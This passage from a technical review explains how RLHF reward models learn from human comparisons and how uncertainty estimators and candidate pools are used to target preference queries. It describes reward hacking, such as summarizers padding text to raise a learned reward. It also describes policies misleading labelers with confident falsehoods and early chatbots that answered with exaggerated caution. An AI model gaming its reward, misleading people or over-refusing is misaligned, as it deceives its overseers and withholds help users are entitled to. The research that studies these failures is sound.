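# Targeting Preference Queries Where Reward Models Disagree or Extrapolate

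## How reward models learn from comparisons and where they go wrong

A reward model is a learned function that predicts, as a number, how much people will like a response or a stretch of behavior. Developers use reward models to train AI systems for tasks where nobody can write a scoring formula, such as summarizing an article well. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better response in each of many pairs, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a second model learns to produce responses that score highly. People judge only a tiny share of the responses a system could give, so the scores for the rest are guesses, and some are badly wrong.

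One proposed remedy is to target preference queries, which ask a person which of two responses is better. Human labels are expensive, so instead of choosing pairs at random, developers can ask about pairs on which several reward models disagree, or about situations the existing data never covered. Targeting queries this way is an old idea in machine learning, with good theory behind it in simple cases. It is much less clear how it affects a reward model that has learned the wrong thing.

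### From choices to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI built an early large example, a summarizer for Reddit posts. They started from a language model that imitated human-written summaries, collected several summaries of each post, and paid people to pick the better of two. The published dataset holds 64,832 of these choices. To make the reward model, they took a copy of the language model, added an output layer that produces a single number, and adjusted the whole network until its numbers predicted the choices. They then trained the summarizer, called the policy, by trial and error to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. A penalty that grew as the summaries became less likely under the original imitation model kept the policy from drifting into text unlike anything the reward model had scored before. People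 preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times the size.

The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that roughly three people in four would choose A. Training searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The loss for each labeled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B.

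Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the prediction at 0.73. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can determine only differences in reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The plain formula makes the choice nearly certain when the gap in reward is large enough, but people occasionally make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random.

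### Many rewards fit the same choices

The formula doesn't represent why somebody preferred A. Suppose that in every pair the labelers saw, the more accurate summary was also the longer one, which is plausible because a longer summary has room for more of the post. Each summary scores 1 or 0 for being accurate and 1 or 0 for being long. The table gives the probability that each of three reward functions assigns to a person choosing the accurate summary.

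| Reward function | Training pairs: accurate and long against inaccurate and short | New pair: accurate and short against inaccurate and long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × accurate | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| accurate + long | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 × long | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All three functions fit the training data equally well but disagree on the new pair. More labels of the same kind cannot distinguish them, so which one the model learns depends on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. Testing on held-out pairs from the same source does not help either, because all three functions score the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a feature people do not care about can be indistinguishable, in preference data, from one they do. It also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can show whether developers have removed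 a bias, such as a preference for length, or merely shifted it to another feature. Only responses from a policy trained on the altered reward can show this.

The real summarizer had a milder version of the problem, even though Stiennon and colleagues had kept only posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (word fragments) to limit the effect of length. They asked labelers to make small edits that improved a summary. Other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. But when the edit also made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

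Newer reward models are still biased by answer length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477). A model unaffected by length should pick the correct answer equally often in both versions, and none of the five did. The oldest picked the correct answer no more often than chance when it was concise, but at a high rate when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to counter verbosity, had the opposite bias and could prefer a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

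### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model may predict 0.50 for two reasons. The first is epistemic uncertainty, which more data removes. For example, if the training data contains no comparisons between a short accurate summary and a long inaccurate one, a few labels on such pairs would show which people prefer. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, which arises because people differ or are inconsistent. Suppose two summaries are equally long and accurate, but one mentions the writer's job and the other the writer's age. If people split evenly over them, ten thousand more labels will only confirm the split. Summarization has a lot of aleatoric uncertainty. Researchers on Stiennon's team agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

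A rule that picks the pairs closest to 50–50 will collect many labels that teach the model nothing. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) reported that aleatoric uncertainty varied widely among pairs of summaries and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty.

One way to separate the two is to use an ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained on the same task with different random seeds, data samples or starting weights. For example, the accuracy reward and the length reward from the table can form an ensemble of two. On the short-accurate against long-inaccurate pair, they predict 0.88 and 0.12, which average to 0.50 with a variance of 0.145. On the job-or-age pair, both predict 0.50, so the average is the same but the variance is zero. The spread of predictions on a single comparison is the ensemble's disagreement, and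 it is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The boundary between the two kinds depends partly on the model's inputs. Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in expertise and values, so some apparent noise becomes predictable once the model has information about the annotator.

### Disagreement and extrapolation

Suppose both members of the ensemble happened to learn the length reward. They would both predict 0.12 on the new pair, so their disagreement would be zero even though both would be wrong about a kind of comparison neither has seen.

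So disagreement is only a stand-in for missing data. The training support is the situations and responses that the labeled comparisons cover, and extrapolation means scoring anything outside it, whether or not the ensemble members agree. Members can also disagree inside the support, where labels are few or contradictory. In practice, members may all make the same error, because they usually share their training data and often start from the same pretrained language model. Gleave and Irving suspected that this shared starting point explained why disagreement in their ensembles tracked actual error only weakly. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of reward errors, because the members often erred together.

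Targeting queries only by disagreement will miss these cases. Targeting by distance from the training data can catch them, but it will also flag many new but harmless examples, such as an ordinary summary of a post about an unfamiliar hobby.

### Three failures with similar names

Reward misgeneralization occurs when a reward model fits its training comparisons but scores new situations contrary to what people want, as the length reward does. The fault is in the reward model alone and exists before anyone trains a policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that it can happen "even from correctly-labeled training data". *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) links it to limited coverage, since people give feedback on a very small subset of the possible prompts and responses, and the reward model errs on the others.

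Overoptimization, also called reward hacking, happens during policy training. Beyond some point, further training raises the learned reward but lowers the gold reward, which is the standard an experiment treats as people's true preference. A summarizer trained on the "accurate + long" reward would improve at first, because accuracy raises the reward. Once it had no more accuracy to gain, it could still raise the reward by padding. Stiennon and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained policies against an early reward model. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavy training the model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) later measured the effect and described it with a curve.

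The two failures are connected because optimization pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. A reward model can be accurate on average over its labeled pairs and still be far off on the responses the policy learns to produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's responses. Still, either failure can occur without the other. A misgeneralizing reward model does little damage if the policy never produces the responses it scores wrongly. And if labelers consistently fall for confident falsehoods, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will still reward the policy for misleading them.

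Goal misgeneralization is a fault in the policy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations despite correct feedback during training. A policy that breaks down and produces gibberish does not count. In the standard example, retold in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a game-playing agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin, but the coin is at the end of every training level, so the agent learns to run to the end of the level. For the summarizer, suppose developers have fixed the reward so that it depends only on accuracy, but every training post is long and detailed. Long summaries earn full reward throughout training, so when given a two-line post, the policy may pad its summary with invented details, even though the reward model would have scored that summary correctly. Extra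 labels train the reward model, so they can affect this failure only indirectly.

### The targeting loop

Procedures for targeting preference queries share a cycle of five steps:

1. Train an ensemble of reward models on the comparisons collected so far, and estimate where its predictions are uncertain or where the data runs out.
2. Assemble a candidate pool of unlabeled comparisons, often from the current policy's own output.
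3. Score the candidates with an acquisition rule, a formula that ranks them by how useful a label would be, and select the best.
4. Show the selected comparisons to people and record their answers.
5. Retrain the reward models, train the policy on the new scores, and begin again.

For the summarizer, the loop should select a comparison between a short accurate summary and a long inaccurate one. If the accuracy reward and the length reward start out equally credible, one answer in favor of the accurate summary makes the accuracy reward about seven times as credible as the length reward, and a second makes it about 55 times as credible. A hundred thousand more of the old comparisons would not change the ratio.

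In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied this loop to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. They sampled many pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked people to compare the pairs on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. They called this way of choosing pairs "a crude approximation" and found that it made performance worse on some tasks.

The idea is older. In 1992 Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in *Query by Committee* to train a committee of learners on the same data and ask next about the input on which the committee splits most evenly. Their simplest case was the game of high-low, in which the learner looks for a hidden threshold between 0 and 1 by choosing points and being told which side of each point the threshold is on. Every labeled point rules out some thresholds, and those that remain form the version space. A question in the middle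 halves it, so ten good questions leave about a thousandth of the original range. Ten random questions leave about a sixth on average, because more and more of them fall where the answer is already certain. With a large committee, choosing the input with the most even split comes close to halving the version space.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, extended the result to a broader class of problems. They also warned that if there are two hidden thresholds, a learner can gain the maximum information from each answer while asking about only one of them, and so keep making the same mistakes about the other. Their algorithm avoids this by filtering its questions from a random stream of natural inputs, the same stream it is later tested on. It also requires noiseless answers and a true rule that the learner can represent. These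 conditions can't be assumed in reward modeling, because people answer inconsistently, a single reward function may not capture what they value, and the policy changes the stream of inputs as it learns.

In high-low, the random questioner also finds the threshold, only later, so the old result shows only that targeting saves labels. Whether the summarizer gains more than that depends on the comparisons available. If one pair in a thousand sets accuracy against length, random labeling will find such a pair after about a thousand labels, and targeting will make the same correction sooner. If the usual source of comparisons contains no such pair, random labeling will never repair the reward, but a targeted search through a wider pool might. If every member of the ensemble already favors length, though, disagreement gives no reason to select such a pair. It therefore remains open whether targeting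 changes what a reward model ends up rewarding or only how many labels it takes to get there.

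## Estimating what a reward model does not know

The targeting loop first scores each candidate comparison by how much the reward model could still learn from a label on it. Most estimators compute this score by comparing the predictions of many reward functions that fit the existing labels about equally well. They differ in how they produce these varied reward functions and in how much computing they need.

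The summarizer from the previous section, whose labeled pairs never set accuracy against length, is a simple test case. If its reward is a × accurate + b × long, the labels determine only that a + b = 2. A good estimator should give low uncertainty on more pairs like these and high uncertainty on the new pair, which compares a short accurate summary with a long inaccurate one.

### Fully fine-tuned ensembles

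The most direct method is to train an ensemble of several complete reward models. Gleave and Irving copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer that outputs a reward, and fine-tuned all the weights. They also bootstrapped the data by flipping a coin, for each member, to decide whether a comparison counted double or not at all, so each member learned from a different half of the labels. They estimated uncertainty as the variance of the members' predicted choice probabilities. The computing needed to train and run an ensemble grows in proportion to its size.

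Gleave and Irving tested whether this estimate helps choose which pairs to label, using reward models with 417 million parameters and the Reddit summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They hid the existing labels and revealed only the 4,096 that each selection method chose. For each label, the method chose from 16 randomly drawn pairs. One method picked the pair whose predicted preference was closest to 50–50, and another picked the pair with the most variance across the ensemble. A third, Thompson sampling, drew one ensemble member at random and picked the pair to which that member gave the highest reward. Over five training runs, none of them produced a significantly more accurate reward model than picking at random. The same was true on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, a kind of text missing from the training data.

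Bad uncertainty estimates were only one possible cause, since the selection formulas might have been at fault or all the pairs might have been about equally informative. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, which let them calculate each ensemble's exact error on every pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error, which would be 1 if both ranked the pairs in the same order, was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, the best result they found. Disagreement therefore accounted for at most 13% of the variation in error. Bootstrapping made no significant difference.

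The ensemble's average prediction was still well calibrated. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people chose that summary about 70% of the time. An ensemble can therefore pass the usual test of its probabilities, calibration, without reliably indicating which of its predictions are wrong.

Gleave and Irving attributed the weak correlation to the members' shared starting point, and the test case shows how this could make the members too alike. Suppose every member starts with a and b at zero. Each label on a familiar pair pushes a and b up by the same amount, so every member ends at a = 1 and b = 1. They all predict 0.50 on the new pair, so their disagreement is zero even though no label bears on that pair. Gleave and Irving conjectured that there is a trade-off, because staying close to the pretrained model also lets fine-tuning work with few labels. They suggested pretraining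 several separate language models, and extrapolated that ensembles of thousands of members might be good enough.

Gleave and Irving tested only one fairly narrow task, and their pool held only existing pairs, so newly written pairs might have shown a benefit. Researchers still use the method. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trains three bootstrapped reward models of 1.7 billion parameters each and treats their disagreement as a sign that an input lies outside the training data. Gleave and Irving found the weakest correlation at that ensemble size.

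### Small heads on a shared backbone

An ensemble needs less compute and memory if its members share almost all of their weights. The pretrained network, or backbone, turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and several small networks, called heads, each turn the embedding into a reward. *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, used 20 heads with two layers of 128 units each. If the embedding has 4,096 numbers, these heads have about 11 million weights in total, a tiny fraction of the weights in a backbone with billions. The backbone stays frozen and runs once per response, regardless of the number of heads.

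This design measures uncertainty as the standard deviation of the heads' rewards for one response. That number can be misleading because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Two heads could agree on every choice while one head's rewards were all 100 higher, which would give a standard deviation of about 71. Yang and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that keeps each head's rewards centered on zero. Gleave and Irving measured the spread of predicted choice probabilities, which avoids the problem because a constant added to all of a head's rewards cancels out. A second penalty in *RewardUQ* pulls each head toward its own random starting weights, which helps keep the heads different.

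### Fixed random priors

Another way to keep heads different is to pair each one with a prior network, a second small network whose random weights never change. Each head's reward is the sum of its own output and its prior network's output. During training, the head learns to compensate for the prior network where there are labels, but elsewhere the random contribution remains and the heads disagree.

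In the test case, suppose one member's prior network contributes a = 1 and b = −1, and another's contributes a = −1 and b = 1. Training on the labels brings both trainable networks to a = 1 and b = 1, as before. The first member's total is then a = 2 and b = 0, so it rewards only accuracy. The second's is a = 0 and b = 2, so it rewards only length. Both fit every label, but on the new pair they predict 0.88 and 0.12.

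In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) attached 100 such pairs of networks to a reward model with nine billion parameters, increasing its size by well under 5%. A separate main head supplies the reward for training the policy and is the only head whose training also adjusts the backbone. They measure uncertainty as the variance of the predicted choice probability across the 100 pairs.

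The size of the disagreement depends partly on the prior scale, a number chosen by the developer that multiplies the prior network's output. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a larger scale makes the members differ more at first, and the trainable part then needs more data and training to compensate. A variance of 0.05 therefore has no fixed meaning. Developers can use variance to rank comparisons within one model, but not to decide whether a reward model is safe to rely on.

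Evidence that priors help came soon after the negative result on summaries. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) added a small network with a built-in prior to BERT, a language model with about 100 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on standard language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. When they chose examples by the added network's uncertainty, they needed only half the labels to match the accuracy of ordinary training. The gain came from the selection, since keeping the added network but choosing examples at random gave much worse results.

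Ordinary ensembles also saved labels in these experiments, though they required more computation, so a shared pretrained model probably does not always ruin an ensemble. Another difference is that the tasks were classification problems rather than comparisons of summaries, on which even researchers often disagree. Picking the examples closest to a tie did not always match the accuracy of ordinary training, which Osband and colleagues attributed to noisy examples.

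### Low-rank adapters

Heads on a frozen backbone can only reweigh what is already in the embedding. If the embedding contains little information about whether a summary is accurate, no head can learn to reward accuracy. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets each member change the backbone with moderate computing resources. It keeps the original weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

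Yang and colleagues trained eight adapters of rank 16, each with its own linear head, and again used the standard deviation of the rewards. The adapters need far less training compute and storage than eight full models. Scoring a response still takes eight passes through the backbone, because each adapter changes the backbone's internal calculations. Because of the compute required, they tested adapters only on models of up to four billion parameters, whereas they tested heads alone on models of up to 32 billion.

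### Laplace approximation on the last layer

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. Developers freeze the backbone, train a linear head, and calculate how sharply the training loss would rise if they moved the head's weights in each direction. The method treats the plausible weights as a bell-shaped distribution around the trained ones. This distribution is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the labels determine the weights well there, and wide where the loss stays almost flat, because many different weights fit about equally well.

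Let d be the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in a pair. In the simplified version that Yang and colleagues used, the calculation is:

H = λI + the sum of d dᵀ over all labeled pairs

variance of the reward gap on a new pair = dᵀ H⁻¹ d

Here I is the identity matrix and λ sets how uncertain the weights are before any labels arrive. In the test case, every labeled pair has d = (1, 1), because the preferred summary is ahead by one on both accuracy and length. With λ = 1 and a thousand labels, the standard deviation of the reward gap is 0.03 for another familiar pair and 1.41 for the new pair, which has d = (1, −1). Another thousand labels on familiar pairs would lower the standard deviation for a familiar pair to 0.02 and leave it unchanged for the new pair. A single label on a pair with d = (1, −1) would lower the new pair's standard deviation to 0.82.

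This formula uses the pairs people compared but not their answers. It therefore measures how far a pair is from the training pairs, not how much models disagree about it, and would flag the new pair even if every member of an ensemble had learned to reward length. The full version gives more weight to pairs that the model predicts are close to 50–50. Yang and colleagues left out these weights because they change whenever the model does, which would mean recalculating the whole sum after every update.

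The method detects only differences that appear in the embedding, and it also flags harmless novelty. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) extended it beyond the last layer by applying it to LoRA weights, and used the uncertainty when choosing the best of several responses. This reduced overoptimization more than an ensemble did.

### Tracking the weights with a Kalman filter

All these methods normally reuse the old data when new labels arrive. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids this with Preference EKF, a method based on the extended Kalman filter. Engineers use Kalman filters to track something they cannot observe directly, such as a vehicle's exact position, from a stream of noisy measurements. Preference EKF treats the reward model's weights as the hidden quantity and each answer from a person as a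 measurement.

The filter keeps a best estimate of the weights and a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related. For a network with 5,000 weights this matrix would have 25 million entries, so Zhou and Biyik restrict the filter to fewer dimensions:

1. They train the network briefly on eight labeled comparisons and record how its weights move.
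2. They extract the 200 main directions of movement. From then on the weights can change only along these directions, and the covariance matrix needs just 40,000 entries.
3. For each new comparison, the filter predicts the answer and then shifts the estimate in proportion to how far the prediction was off. It approximates the Bradley–Terry curve by a straight line at the current estimate, which reduces the update to a short calculation.
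4. The covariance shrinks in the directions on which the answer had some bearing.

Drawing 100 sets of weights from the resulting distribution gives an ensemble without training one, and the spread of its predictions is the uncertainty.

Zhou and Biyik compared the filter with four other methods on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, with 60 queries per task. The reward models were small networks, and a formula generated the answers, with some errors mixed in. The filter predicted held-out answers better than the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods, and about as well as last-layer Monte Carlo, which draws many samples of the final layer's weights. The filter took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for Laplace (applied here to the whole network) and 780 for Monte Carlo. Its probabilities were also the best calibrated of the five by the most common measure.

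However, the better estimator improved only slightly with queries it selected rather than random ones. The table shows this improvement for each method, scored by the area under the curve of predictive fit as labels accumulate.

| Method | Gain from choosing queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Preference EKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
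| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer Monte Carlo | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

The ensemble benefited most, and its members were small networks that each started from different random weights. This fits Gleave and Irving's explanation, although the tasks are too different to confirm it. With chosen queries, the filter still beat the ensemble by 0.05, so on average the filter would still have been ahead with random ones. Improving how a model learns from each label can therefore help more than improving how the labels are picked.

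When Zhou and Biyik replaced the formula with answers from crowdworkers, all five methods fit the data poorly and none did better with chosen queries. They think this is probably because the workers' preferences differed, whereas the filter assumes a single bell-shaped distribution around one set of weights. They also leave open whether the filter would work for reward models the size of large language models. On image-based tasks, they ran the filter only on the head.

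### How the language-model estimators compare

Yang and colleagues compared four estimators on language models: heads, LoRA adapters, last-layer Laplace and dropout. For dropout, they repeated each prediction 20 times, switching off a random part of the network's internal values each time, and measured the spread. They trained models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs.

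Their most useful measure for targeting is the confident-and-wrong rate, the share of all test pairs on which the model is confident in one response but people preferred the other. These are the errors that targeting by uncertainty is most likely to miss. Each response gets an interval, its reward plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty, and the model counts as confident if the two intervals do not overlap. For example, suppose response A has a reward of 2, response B has a reward of 1, and the multiple is 2. If both uncertainties are 0.2, the intervals run from 1.6 to 2.4 and from 0.6 to 1.4, so the model is confident in A. If both are 0.3, the intervals run from 1.4 to 2.6 and from 0.4 to 1.6, so they overlap and the model is not confident.

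The comparison also uses two measures of calibration. Expected calibration error groups predictions by their probability and averages the gap between the predicted probability and how often people made that choice. Expected bound calibration error does the same for the upper and lower limits, but counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the limit. Expected calibration error was below 0.10, and expected bound calibration error was typically below 0.04. Neither measure shows whether an estimator can identify which of its predictions are wrong. For example, limits of 0 and 1 on every pair would give a bound calibration error of zero but wouldn't help in choosing a query.

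Laplace came first in most settings on a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones, but heads beat it on one of the three training sets. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of estimator. Heads and Laplace, which depend on a frozen embedding, did much better when the backbone was already a reward model, trained on about 26 million comparisons, than when it was a general-purpose language model. With a general-purpose backbone, LoRA and dropout outperformed them. Gains shrank as models grew, because confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose. With heads on the 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model, the bound error rose sharply.

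Starting from an existing reward model, as advised, has a drawback for targeting queries. The estimator measures the uncertainty that remains after the new labels. It does not account for the 26 million earlier comparisons, so if they gave the backbone a preference for length, the uncertainty estimate may not reflect it.

All the final tests used RewardBench, a public benchmark with sections on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. It comes from a different source than the training data, but its designers did not build it to fall outside the range of that data, and Yang and colleagues did not sort its pairs by their distance from the training comparisons. The results therefore don't show whether uncertainty rises outside that range. The study also did not use the uncertainty estimates to choose which pairs to label.

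### Checks before using an estimator

Developers can test an estimator on labels they already have before they pay for new ones. They can start by withholding one kind of comparison. For the summarizer, they would remove every pair in which the shorter summary is more accurate, train on the rest, and compare uncertainty on the removed pairs with uncertainty on familiar ones. If uncertainty is no higher on the removed pairs, the estimator will not find similar gaps elsewhere. The confident-and-wrong rate on the removed pairs shows how many errors the estimator would miss. Developers can also include some new but harmless pairs to see how many labels would be wasted on them.

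A second check tests whether the uncertainty estimate distinguishes missing data from human disagreement. Developers can ask several people about the same pairs and find those that split opinion evenly. Once the reward model has trained on a reasonable number of similar pairs, its uncertainty on these should be low, even though its prediction stays near 0.50. Uncertainty on the withheld comparisons should also fall once some of them return to the training set. If uncertainty stays high in either case, the estimate probably reflects noise or an arbitrary setting.

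Third, developers can repeat Gleave and Irving's correlation test, with a stronger reward model supplying the true probabilities. They should calculate the correlation separately for familiar and withheld pairs, since a strong overall correlation could come entirely from the familiar ones. Repeating the test with other random seeds, prior scales and ensemble sizes shows whether the ranking of pairs is stable. If a new seed produces a very different list of the most uncertain pairs, the list is mostly due to chance.

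The last check is a trial against random selection with the same number of labels. Developers hide the labels in an existing dataset, use the estimator to choose which ones to reveal, and compare the resulting reward model with one trained on a random choice. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) made a similar comparison when choosing which pairs to send to a slower, more capable AI judge. Sending pairs the reward model was uncertain about worked better than sending random pairs at the same cost. For preference queries, the trial should use the same backbone, label budget and kind of candidates as the real project, because an estimator that reduced the number of labels needed for classification with BERT may not do so for summaries.

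## Producing the candidate comparisons

An acquisition rule can choose only among the comparisons in its candidate pool. If none of them distinguishes between two rival reward functions, no query the rule selects will do so, even if its uncertainty estimates are perfect. The pool therefore limits which errors the targeting loop can correct, and the rule affects how many labels each correction takes.

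*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the limit of a pool of recorded situations with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit the people on its current track unless someone diverts it. Suppose that in every recorded situation, either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people than the other. A reward that counts casualties and a reward that forbids actively harming anyone then always favor the same action. They differ only when the current track has more people and the other track is not empty, so a pool without such a case cannot show which reward is right.

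The problem is milder if useful pairs are only rare, as when one pair of summaries in a thousand requires a choice between accuracy and length. For each label, Gleave and Irving's selection methods chose from 16 random pairs. A pool that small would contain a useful pair only 1.6% of the time, so even a perfect selection rule could not pick one more often than that, though this is still about 16 times the rate of random selection. A pool of 5,000 pairs would contain at least one useful pair 99% of the time.

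In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies from a chatbot. At each turn, the crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two replies, so the conversations got steadily worse. The resulting data covered bad behavior thoroughly but gave little guidance on how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. Some early policies responded to any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

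Developers can fill the pool from five main sources:

| Source | What it adds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stored dataset | Cheap candidates, often with labels already attached | Its gaps are permanent |
| Current policy | The responses the reward model will have to score next | The responses may be too alike |
| Many different models | A wider range of styles and mistakes | The policy may never produce many of them |
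| Synthesized behavior | Cases built to be informative | It needs a good generator, and people may not understand the results |
| New environments or prompts | Situations in which the current reward may fail | It needs a simulator or a large supply of situations |

### Stored datasets and other models' responses

Stored datasets are convenient for research because revealing a label that already exists costs nothing. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects queries in batches of 50 from Anthropic's existing comparisons and repeats the experiment with 50 random seeds. Few teams could pay people to label that many runs. Stored datasets are good for comparing acquisition rules, but they cannot show which queries the same rules would select from a wider pool.

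Responses from other models widen the range of candidates. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) built one of the largest collections, with 3.6 trillion tokens, using 131 base language models, 53 chat models, and 78 checkpoints saved during the training of a single model. The collection needs no human labels because the reward model first learns only to recognize whether two responses came from the same model.

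Even a mixture of models may not separate the rival rewards. If a strong model's summaries are both longer and more accurate than a weak model's, a reward for length and a reward for accuracy will rank every strong–weak pair the same way. Developers need to vary length independently of accuracy, for example by asking the strong model for short summaries and the weak one for long ones.

Responses that are too far from the policy's own can also make the reward model less useful. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models trained on pairs of responses from the policy's starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, or from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labeled the pairs and judged the resulting policies. The win rate was 26.8% with Qwen's responses and 22.4% with Gemini's. Using both raised it to 30.7%, but the score on HealthBench, a more objective medical benchmark, stayed at 0.30. The paper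 suggests that the extra responses mostly taught superficial features that appeal to an AI judge.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons would not have revealed such a problem. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), reward models were trained on responses from a weaker model, a stronger model or the policy. All of them improved on validation data from their own source, but those trained on the weaker or stronger model's responses did not improve results on the downstream task. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise finds that the AI judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test set is not necessarily the best to train a policy against.

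### Fresh samples from the current policy

Researchers usually keep the pool relevant by collecting new comparisons from each version of the policy. Bai and colleagues did this roughly weekly for about five weeks. They trained the best policy they could, let crowdworkers talk to it and choose between its replies, added those choices to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. They reasoned that their reward models were unreliable at high scores because the earlier data contained few very good responses, and that a policy trained for high scores would supply more.

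To check that the benefit did not come just from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on about the same amount of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from their initial model. The other used about 15,000 from that model, 15,000 from the weekly policies, and 15,000 from a method that generated several replies, usually 16, and kept those an earlier reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Its data was also more varied, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of fresh samples.

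Better responses were also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between the initial model's responses, but only 67% of choices between the weekly policies' responses. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more uniform, which would reduce variety in the pool. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by deploying several versions of the policy at once.

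*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar process for Meta's chatbot, with weekly batches that added up to 1.4 million comparisons and five rounds of policy training. Meta collected new data before each round because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy starts producing different responses. To make the two responses in each pair less alike, it sampled them from different model variants and varied the temperature. When annotators judged one response significantly better, the helpfulness reward model matched their choice on 80.7% of pairs, but it matched on only 54.7% when they saw almost no difference.

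In both projects, people labeled the pairs that came up in their conversations, without an acquisition rule. Fresh sampling keeps the reward model accurate where the policy currently operates, but it does not target situations missing from the training prompts.

### Synthesizing behavior with ReQueST

Reddy and colleagues built ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) to ask about behavior that nobody has recorded. It constructs a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, and shows it to a person before any agent carries it out. The method has four steps:

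1. **Learn how the environment works.** An agent takes random actions, and a generative model learns from the recordings how episodes begin and how each action changes the state. For images, an encoder first compresses each frame into a short list of numbers.
2. **Synthesize queries.** An optimizer searches for one trajectory for each of the four objectives described below.
3. **Ask for labels.** The person marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe. These are ratings, though Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could take their place.
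4. **Retrain and repeat.** An ensemble of four networks learns to predict the labels. When the person is satisfied with what the queries reveal about the reward model, an agent uses it to plan.

The first objective maximizes the ensemble's disagreement, measured by how far each member's predictions are from the average. The second maximizes predicted reward, to find bad behavior that the model overrates. The third minimizes predicted reward, because unsafe behavior is rare in ordinary data and the model needs examples of it. The fourth maximizes novelty, measured by distance from the trajectories already labeled.

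Each search maximizes the following sum:

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

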